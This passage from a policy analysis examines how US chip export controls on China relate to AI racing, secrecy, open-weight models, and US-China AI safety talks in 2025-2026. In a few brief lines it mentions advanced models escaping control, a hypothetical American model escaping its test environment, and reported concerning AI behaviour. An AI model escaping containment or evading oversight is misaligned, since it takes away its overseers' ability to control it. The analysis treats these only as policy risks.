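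Each side's leverage also weakens as the other finds substitutes. In July 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, to secure a supply of magnets that doesn't depend on China. In the example, if new mines and stockpiles reduced the harm from a cutoff from 10 to 5, Washington would issue the control unless it thought a cutoff was more than 80 percent likely. China is likewise replacing Nvidia chips with Ascend chips, which weakens future American threats and gives Beijing another reason to refuse the H20. Each side therefore has some reason to use its leverage before it weakens further, and neither can be sure when the other will decide that it no longer needs the truce.

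The arrangement also requires that each government be able to lift its own restrictions. Trump could suspend the Affiliates Rule within days because it was only a regulation. If Congress writes the ban on Blackwell sales into law, he will have one less concession to offer, and Beijing will have less reason to limit its retaliation in the hope of getting it.

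## Are both countries racing harder and hiding more because of the controls?

Both countries have put more into AI since 2022. In China, the push to make chips at home is the part of that effort most clearly linked to the controls. Chinese leaders have shown much less interest in superintelligence. A cutoff of magnets puts pressure on American carmakers, but it doesn't show how hard China is working on AI. American officials were talking about beating China years before BIS wrote the October 2022 rules. The controls give Chinese developers a new reason to hide which chips they use, but these developers also let anyone download models that American companies would keep to themselves.

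### What Beijing wants from AI

On April 25, 2025, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen leaders, held its first study session on AI since 2018. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the state media summary. Xi Jinping told his colleagues that China had to "win superiority" in AI and master high-end chips and basic software, so that it would control its own AI hardware and software. He also told them to focus on applications and called for systems to monitor AI's risks and respond to emergencies. The summary contains plenty of competitive language but no mention of AGI.

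AI Plus, announced in 2024, is Beijing's main program for applying AI. It aims to integrate AI into 90 percent of China's economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI Plus blueprint does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an aging population.

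The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, mentions general AI. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to explore "pathways towards general AI" and to study the feasibility of very large computing clusters. A separate list of brain research projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". The plan gives no deadline or budget for any of these.

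The language on chips is much stronger. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and several other technologies, in a section whose title refers to victory in battle. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* finds clues to what those measures might be in an article from the journal of the Central Party School, which trains officials. The article gives the American CHIPS and Science Act and the European Chips Act as examples of unconventional means. So at least one official publication justified more state support by pointing to Western subsidies. Trivium China takes the language to mean that policymakers may move faster and use more tools than before, though no document from that month's meetings called for massive new subsidies.

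Most of the AI content in China's 15th Five-Year Plan is about putting the technology to use. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) reviewed all 30 mentions of AI and found a shift from the previous plan, which treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. The new plan also has more on safety, including algorithm registration, security assessments and risk management throughout a model's life, but the only dangers it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had built seven of the world's 28 smartest language models.

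Beijing plans to make computing cheaper for small and medium-sized companies and to let the market build and run much of it. A government that wanted to reach superintelligence first would probably give its scarce chips to one or two developers instead. Beijing also plans to explore computing infrastructure outside China, which the November 2026 rule on rented compute will make harder. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on China, reports that Chinese leaders press AI companies to use domestic chips but haven't applied the same pressure to how those companies train their models.

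### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but they fear that an American race would provoke China to race too. They doubt that the race has started, mainly because neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and because Chinese officials, at least in public, neither talk nor act as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that Washington isn't racing consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

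In his 2026 chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of them believe it and others may be inflating the threat. He goes further in a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), arguing that the AGI race that does exist is mostly between American companies. He and Kristy Loke made the same case in The Wire China in 2025, writing that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought that current methods probably wouldn't reach it.

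These publications provide less support than the same number of independent ones would. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote three of them, the Transformer article is based on a paper he co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues cite him. The texts of the AI Plus program and the five-year plan are better evidence because they are the Chinese government's own instructions to officials about what to work on.

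The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, publicly laid out a path to superintelligence. Moonshot's actions are stronger evidence than these statements. If the White House is right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on new Nvidia chips in Thailand, then a Chinese company obtained the best hardware and used it to try to catch up with the leading American models. Governments can also join such a race late. The US government didn't start this one, and the Chinese government could adopt a Chinese company's goal once that company looked likely to reach it.

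Official silence is weak evidence too, because a government with a secret superintelligence program wouldn't put it in a five-year plan. But a program on the American scale would need a huge data center full of chips, which is harder to hide than intentions. The satellite images of Huawei's flagship site show that it has only a small fraction of the compute of the largest American site. Beijing could still be preparing for such a program, or could rely on clusters abroad, but it would struggle to run one of that size secretly at home.

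Spending figures also suggest that Chinese companies are investing less in AI than American ones. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, while American companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. State money adds to the Chinese total. The state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of financing for AI companies over five years in January 2025, though much of that would be loans.

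But Chinese companies may be spending little because they can't buy the chips they want. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale. If she is right, the controls cause some of the restraint that Rendall and colleagues see in China, and supporters of the controls could fairly claim it as a success. That restraint could disappear if chips became plentiful.

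Some of the restraint has nothing to do with chips. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, believes AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, also doubts that bigger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that the country's advantage "was never about building the largest model" and lay in its many factories and its many uses for AI (Asia Times (2026)).

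Based on public evidence, Rendall and colleagues are probably right about the Chinese government. Their argument is weaker as a description of the whole rivalry, because a country can race hard for chip independence or industrial use without caring about superintelligence. Beijing is racing in that sense. A rush to build chip factories or put chatbots in hospitals is much less likely to end in a loss of control over AI than a rush to build the most powerful system.

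### Did the controls make Washington talk about winning?

Americans were talking about an AI race at least five years before the broad chip controls. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defense and technology circles took notice at once. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

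Talk of a race helped produce the controls. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China might overtake the United States and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Some people who had worked on or around the commission later helped write the October 2022 rules. According to Triolo in The Cairo Review, the controls also drew on AI safety research. Researchers had studied control over compute as a way to stop anyone from misusing AI, and around 2021 and 2022 the idea narrowed to keeping compute from China.

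Transformer says that the rules were partly driven by fear of AGI. That fear clearly grew in the Biden White House after ChatGPT came out, but this was after the October 2022 rules, so the increase can explain only the later ones. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the research groups that the article describes as influential, though this would hardly give the author a reason to exaggerate their influence.

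Under Trump, officials kept talking about winning the AI race while they loosened the controls. In the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", they wrote that it was "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, selling Nvidia chips to China is a way to win, which weakens the claim by Rendall and colleagues that looser controls show a country isn't racing. If one administration tightened the controls to win and the next loosened them for the same reason, the talk of winning doesn't depend on the controls.

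Talk of a race with China has also been used against safety rules. Arbel and Tokson note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that one of Trump's first acts in January 2025 was to revoke Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. Sacks defended the decision by pointing to DeepSeek's R1, but R1 came out the day Trump signed the revocation, so Sacks was justifying the decision after the fact. Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, made a similar argument. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though his stated objection was that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

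These two American cases come closest to skipped safety steps, and neither followed a change in the chip rules. Opponents of safety regulation cited Chinese competition when the chip controls were tight and kept citing it when they were loose, although a wider US lead was supposed to make such regulation easier to pass.

American talk may raise Chinese effort even if the controls don't. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the US AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it suggests that an American slogan could weaken Chinese safety policy without any change in the supply of chips.

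### What Chinese developers and officials hide

Beijing now restricts travel by some of its leading AI engineers. In early 2025 officials advised AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States, and since the start of 2026 they have limited foreign travel by top specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to the Ukrainian news site Internetua, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also need permission, even for short trips. That followed new rules, effective September 15, that let officials block the departure of anyone they consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

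Bloomberg's sources tied these restrictions to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, rather than to the chip controls. Officials feared losing more people and technology the same way, and Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo the purchase. According to the Korean outlet iNews24, China already limited travel by academics, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies. Beijing has therefore extended an old practice to private AI companies, because it now considers their engineers strategic assets. The chip controls may have encouraged that view, but nobody in these reports says so.

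The controls do, however, give companies a reason to hide what hardware they train on. Tsinghua University disclosed in its GLM-130B paper, posted two days before the October 2022 rules, that it had trained the model on 96 servers of Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek could be just as open about training V3 on H800s, since those chips had been legal to buy. A company that published the same details about smuggled chips would expose its supplier to prosecution and might be put on the Entity List itself.

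Not every omission in a Chinese paper conceals the use of smuggled chips. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety, even though it had no export rule to evade. American companies have generally become less open since then, and Triolo expects them to stop releasing their most advanced systems publicly at all. Beijing and American allies would then have to guess how close those companies are to AGI. Commercial rivalry produces secrecy everywhere, so only Chinese secrecy beyond that level can be attributed to the controls.

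The best-documented concealment is in chipmaking. Huawei obtained its TSMC dies through a shell company, and it doesn't say who makes the memory it sells under its own brand. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers on the prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen worked under false names, and that people involved compared the project to the Manhattan Project. China seems to have a secret national program, but its goal is a machine for printing chips. Without export restrictions, these companies would have had little to hide.

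### Why a country short of chips gives its models away

Chinese companies have meanwhile published a great deal. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu AI) and Moonshot have moved from a mix of open and closed models toward open ones. Jin and colleagues suggest that the controls may have helped. A shortage of chips could encourage openness in several ways:

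- A developer with too few chips to serve many users can let them run the model on their own hardware.
- Outside programmers adapt the model with their own chips and time. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models.
- A user who has downloaded a model keeps it even if a foreign company or government later cuts off access. Huawei had a similar reason to develop an open operating system after it lost access to parts of Android.

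To test the idea, Jin and colleagues counted "forks" on GitHub, which are personal copies of shared code projects that programmers can change. Around major American policy events, forks of language model projects linked to China rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. Forks of projects linked to the United States rose by 0.012 per project per week. The gap was widest around export controls that directly limited access to compute.

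Timing is a problem here too, because ChatGPT came out soon after the October 2022 rules, and DeepSeek released V3 just over three weeks after the December 2024 rules. If the period studied around each event included these releases, some of the extra forks were a response to the new models. Jin and colleagues again claim only an association, and they note that both countries' governments supported open-source AI before the controls. Beijing was encouraging open innovation as early as 2015 and made open source part of its national digital strategy in 2021.

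A company that is behind also has commercial reasons to publish its models. People who won't pay for the second-best model may still download it for free, and a popular free model takes business from the leader. Meta released its Llama models this way even though it was not short of chips, while Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed, including Qwen3-Max in September 2025. Chip scarcity probably makes openness more attractive to Chinese developers, but it is unlikely to be their main reason for publishing models. A company that took a clear lead might well stop publishing them.

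Open weights reveal only part of what a rival government wants to know. American researchers can download a Chinese model and test its abilities the day it comes out, which makes an unpleasant surprise less likely. They can't see which chips trained it, what data went into it, or what the company is training next. The controls seem to push Chinese developers to hide their inputs while giving them some reason to share the results. In the formal models, a rival's hidden progress makes a mutual slowdown fragile, so information about training runs in progress would help an agreement more than finished AI models would.

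### Which changes can be dated to a control?

ChatGPT came out so soon after the first broad controls that either could explain almost any change after 2022. The tariffs of April 2025 also overlapped with the halt in H20 sales. Changes that came before ChatGPT, or that would make little sense without an export rule, are therefore the useful evidence.

| Change | When | Connection to a control | Other explanations |
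|---|---|---|---|
| Secret EUV program | From about 2019 | Strong: ASML couldn't ship EUV machines to China | Self-sufficiency goals dating from 2015 |
| Silence about training chips | After 2022 | Strong where the chips are restricted | Commercial secrecy |
| Third round of China's national chip fund | May 2024 | Possible: seven months after tighter rules | Earlier rounds came in 2014 and 2019 |
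| Politburo session on AI | April 2025 | Possible: same month as the H20 halt | Tariffs, DeepSeek's success |
| AI Plus | 2024 and 2025 | None visible | ChatGPT, slow growth, an aging population |
| Travel limits on private AI staff | 2025 and 2026 | None visible | Meta's purchase of Manus, older limits on scientists |
| American talk of winning | From 2017 | Came before the broad controls | China's 2017 AI plan, company lobbying |

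The third round of China's chip fund was due in 2024 anyway, because the government had started a new round every five years. Its timing is therefore weak evidence of a response to the American controls, although news reports linked the two. The controls might better explain the round's size. It raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), 69 percent more than the second round, which was 47 percent larger than the first. This faster growth is consistent with extra effort after 2022 but doesn't prove it.

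Xi's demand for self-reliance, which he made at the 2025 Politburo session, also predates the chip controls. At the 2018 session he said that China must keep the core technologies of AI firmly in its own hands. This was four years before the broad rules, though only months after Washington had nearly shut down the Chinese telecom company ZTE by cutting off its American parts. According to DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), official Chinese ambitions in high technology "stretch back decades". The controls made these ambitions more urgent and showed Beijing which parts it most needed to replace.

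Beijing promised "unconventional measures" on chips three months after Washington loosened the controls by offering the H200, which suggests that the controls aren't the main source of Chinese effort. Distrust of the American supply may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain the promise well on its own. Several researchers noticed confidence in the new plan, and one of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials were still talking about catching up (MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026)).

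The November 2026 rule offers a cleaner test than any of these events because Beijing had already put its priorities in writing when BIS issued it. If Chinese officials respond by reserving large clusters for one or two developers, or by telling companies to stop publishing their best models, the change will be hard to attribute to ChatGPT or to existing plans. If they only buy more Ascend chips and continue AI Plus, the controls will have intensified the race to make chips without starting a race to superintelligence.

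## What have the controls done to trust and to talks on AI safety?

American and Chinese officials have held only two known rounds of formal talks on AI since the broad chip controls began in October 2022, one in May 2024 and one in September 2026. China isn't known to have canceled any AI meeting over the controls, though. The talks and the leaders' summits have produced principles on keeping humans in charge of weapons and a promise to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but no limits on what either country may build.

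| When and where | What the two sides agreed on AI | What BIS was doing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | To keep talking | Had tightened the controls seven months earlier |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Tightened them about two weeks later |
| October 2025, Busan | AI is a promising area for cooperation | Left them unchanged |
| May 2026, Beijing | To start a new dialogue on AI | Had loosened them in January |
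| September 2026, New York and Washington | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Issued no new chip rule |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | Had tightened them three days earlier |

### Two agendas in Geneva, then a gap

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two sides' public accounts, which suggest that they wanted to discuss different things. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included people who worked on AI safety and critical technology. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation,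 with support from the technical agencies, and seems to have seen the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship. The Chinese delegation objected strongly to American pressure on China's AI industry, including the chip controls. It also wanted the United Nations at the center of any global rules, which the Americans did not endorse.

The meeting ended without a joint statement or project. The chip dispute can't have helped, but a first meeting between rivals seldom produces much. Both governments called the talks constructive and wanted more of them.

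In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. About two weeks later, BIS issued its rules on memory and chipmaking tools, and China banned mineral exports to the United States the next day. Neither government withdrew the statement. It required little of them, since each has its own reasons to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war, whichever country leads in AI.

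The second round of talks never reached the agenda after Trump took office in 2025, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at Fudan University's AI governance center. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as "relatively lukewarm" about safety talks and more interested in chip controls. The gap in talks therefore followed a change of US president rather than a Chinese walkout.

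Beijing has suspended other talks to punish Washington. It suspended climate talks and several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over US arms sales to the island. It could have done the same to the AI talks after each round of chip rules, but apparently didn't.

### What the two governments announced in 2026

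Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On May 19, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced a dialogue by then, and Trump sounded unsure what he had agreed to. He told Fox News that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", though he added that he wanted some guardrails (interview transcribed by Geopolitechs).

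Both sides played down the role of chips at that summit. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the controls "not a major topic". Trump first said that they hadn't come up and then that they had. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the silence partly to the growth of China's own chip industry, which made relief from the controls less urgent for Beijing. During the visit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Orders on that scale would have more than doubled the computing power China had legally imported. But Fudan University noted later that month that Nvidia had delivered none, and according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, the licensed chips still weren't being shipped in September.

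The two sides have held the new dialogue at least once. On September 20, days before Xi's visit to Washington, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent called the whole meeting "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)). Neither description reveals what they said about AI.

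After the Washington summit each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
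| Warnings | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred term for AI and doesn't mean that they are negotiating about AI far beyond human ability. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both governments had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The two governments' accounts otherwise match closely, and neither mentions chips. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

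About a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). His administration still kept preparing for the talks. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing those methods would go well beyond exchanging views, because a country's tests show which dangers it worries about and how well it can detect them.

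It is unclear whether the November round took place. On October 8, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the reporter to the department in charge (Wallstreetcn). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the talks as due on November 17. Two days later, Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves in Shenzhen, but their meeting was a poor substitute for a working session because it lasted only about an hour and also covered trade and Iran.

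The reports from Shenzhen are not fully consistent. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), from a news aggregator, reports that the leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global rules for AI the same day, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

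On his return, Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without involving a human (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This may be what "minimum guardrails" referred to. It covers much more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Almost any system involves a human somewhere, so a commander who approves a list of a thousand AI-chosen targets in a minute might satisfy the agreement.

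### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the controls

In public, Chinese officials mostly keep the chip dispute and the AI dialogue separate. On November 16, the day BIS filed its rule on rented compute, a reporter asked spokesperson Mao Ning whether a new American pact with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the coming summit. According to China News Service, Mao objected to drawing ideological lines in AI and forming closed, exclusive circles, but said only that the two sides were in touch about the meeting. In September, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, had said China was willing to continue AI exchanges with Washington. Xinhua reports that he called them part of building a stable relationship based on respect, fairness and equality.

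The Commerce Ministry is more combative, but its complaints are about other issues. Its protest against the November rule in effect alleged bad faith over the trade truce. The ministry's public account of the September talks mentions tariffs and AI together, but not chips.

Scholars link the chip controls to AI talks more openly. The Fudan University researchers call the chip issue the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. They object to the terms of the January 2026 rule as well as to the denial of better chips. Testing chips in the United States before export makes Chinese buyers fear tampering and hidden backdoors. Beijing might also see paying the US government a share of the price as letting Washington profit from China's data centers and set the rules for its supply chain. The researchers conclude that China is unlikely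 to accept conditional approval in place of fair market access. But they also think China is willing to discuss AI safety, and they don't make relief from the controls a condition for doing so.

Chinese state media and commentators offer the harshest interpretations. In July 2026, Asia Times summarized their view that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries. They expected Washington to tighten its controls regardless of the talks, and it tightened them four months later.

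This evidence doesn't show what Xi's advisers say in private. Officials choose their public statements for effect, and the three university research assistants don't set policy. But a government that wanted an excuse to avoid safety talks would have loudly blamed the controls, and Beijing has rarely done so since Geneva.

### Cooperation among researchers

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of leading researchers, brought together Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the United States, Andrew Yao of China and others at least four times between October 2023 and July 2025. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, for example that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Yao, Russell and Bengio also wrote a paper with 22 others on managing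 extreme AI risks, which Science published in May 2024. In April 2025, at the height of the tariff dispute, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from major American and Chinese institutions, met in Singapore and drew up a common list of safety research priorities.

Companies have taken part too. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had sent people to two unofficial meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. Anthropic is also one of the strongest supporters of the controls, and evidently saw no contradiction between supporting them and joining the talks.

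All these contacts came after the October 2022 rules, so the controls didn't prevent them. But the US has since restricted some of the participants. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped host the March 2024 dialogue on red lines, and BIS listed it a year later. BIS cited support for China's military in both cases. A listing doesn't forbid conversation, but it makes American universities and companies more cautious, and it shows other Chinese organizations that joining a safety effort won't protect them from being listed.

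Joint AI research between the United States and China had nearly stopped growing before the first broad chip rules. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest growth in that period. The slowdown came during the pandemic and after several years of American investigations into scientists with Chinese ties. The count covers all of AI, of which safety is a small part, and it ends too early to show any further effect of the controls.

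Surveys measure trust even less precisely. The Pew Research Center found that 33 percent of Americans called China an enemy in the spring of 2025, down from 42 percent a year earlier, after two and a half years of chip controls. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) reports that 57 percent of the American experts CSIS surveyed in 2026 thought that relations hadn't truly stabilized. Neither survey asked Chinese officials, whose trust in American promises matters most here and whom no pollster can question freely.

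### Why the talks resumed

The controls don't seem to have been what kept the two governments apart, so loosening them in January 2026 probably doesn't explain why the two met again, although the dates fit. Washington had been the side reluctant to talk, and Beijing was turning down the chips that Washington had offered, so the offer is unlikely to have drawn Beijing into talks. Trump said in May that China hadn't approved purchases of the H200 "because they chose not to".

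Fear of what new models could do is a better explanation. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected organizations, citing a leap in hacking ability. A month later, during the Beijing summit, Bessent told CNBC that Mythos was a "step function jump" and that more were coming from OpenAI and Google. In the same answer, he said the two countries would work out how to keep such models away from "non-state actors". The Fudan University researchers also name Mythos among the developments that alarmed regulators and banks before the summit and gave both governments a reason to talk.

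According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fudan University, officials had narrowed the agenda to three dangers: advanced models failing or escaping control, autonomous weapons acting in unintended ways, and terrorists or criminals attacking with open-weight models. Cooperation on these dangers requires less trust than most arms control does. A warning from Beijing that a criminal group is using AI to attack banks would help Washington even if Washington trusted Beijing on nothing else.

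Real incidents probably also shaped the September agreement. OpenAI had disclosed a series of cases of unexpected or concerning behavior by its AI, and CBS News pointed readers to them in its story about the new channel. By then, each government could imagine mistaking a malfunction in the other's AI for an attack.

Two less dramatic changes made it easier to act on the fear. The truce of October 2025 had given the trade negotiators a regular channel, and they took over the AI talks. In March 2026 David Sacks ended his term as the White House's AI adviser, and Bessent then became the main American voice on AI with China. Officials also needed something to announce at a planned presidential visit. Mythos is the best explanation for the timing and for the focus on outsiders, but without the truce Washington might have had no channel to use.

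Supporters of the controls can instead attribute the talks to the American lead in AI. Bessent, who runs the talks, said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that the lead was also why China wanted to discuss guardrails. His explanation matches Anthropic's prediction that a large American lead favors talks. The Fudan researchers reply that by March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Chinese commentators attribute the talks to American fear of falling behind. Each side tells its own public that the other agreed to talk out of weakness, so neither account is very credible without evidence from inside the two governments.

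### Do the controls keep the talks shallow?

The resumption shows that American and Chinese officials can meet, and even agree on principles, while the controls are in force, but not that they trust each other enough for an agreement that would require either of them to give something up. A government can promise to keep humans involved in military decisions without slowing any of its training runs. Under a mutual pause on advanced models, however, a country that kept its word could lose badly if the other cheated.

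The incident channel falls somewhere between these. Washington couldn't warn Beijing that an American model had escaped its test environment without revealing that the model could do so. Berkowitz notes that the governments haven't said which incidents would call for a warning or how much they would tell each other. EconoTimes adds that nobody has said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. If either government used the channel to report its own embarrassing failure, that would be better evidence of trust than another summit.

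The controls could make deeper cooperation harder in at least two ways. First, Chinese officials who see them as proof that Washington wants to hold China down will suspect that any proposed limit on AI has the same purpose. Second, a company that used smuggled chips has to keep that secret, so it can hardly discuss its training runs frankly with American testers, which could restrict the exchange Bessent hopes for.

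But the most visible obstacle to the talks has been Trump. In Washington, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)), and much the same happened in Shenzhen. Trump cited competition, which is also the usual reason for the controls. So an American determination to stay ahead may explain both the controls and the shallow talks, and a president with that aim could refuse to limit American AI even if BIS repealed every chip rule.

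Xi's appeals are weak evidence of what China would sign. He gives up nothing by making them while Trump keeps refusing, and the country that is behind gains most from a slowdown. Chris McGuire, who helped write the controls, thinks safety talks are useful but would tighten the controls at the same time to maximize the American lead. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, considers technology talks with China to involve much process and little substance, which also fairly describes the Geneva talks.

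The order of events doesn't suggest that the controls determined how much the talks produced. The May meeting, which followed the loosening of controls in January, produced only an agreement to hold more talks. The summit held three days after the November rule produced a broader statement on military AI than any before it. Officials had probably settled most of that text before BIS acted, and six meetings are too few to establish a pattern. Still, if Beijing had been withholding safety cooperation until it got chips, it would probably have offered more in May and less in November.

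The November rule may have done more harm to China's confidence that Washington keeps its word, because Beijing believed it had an understanding that there would be no new technology curbs. American distrust came before the controls and helped produce them. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent was still warning of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

The trust that exists seems to be mostly between Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the dialogue that Biden and Xi started did not continue after the last change of president.

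## Could chip access be traded for safety commitments?

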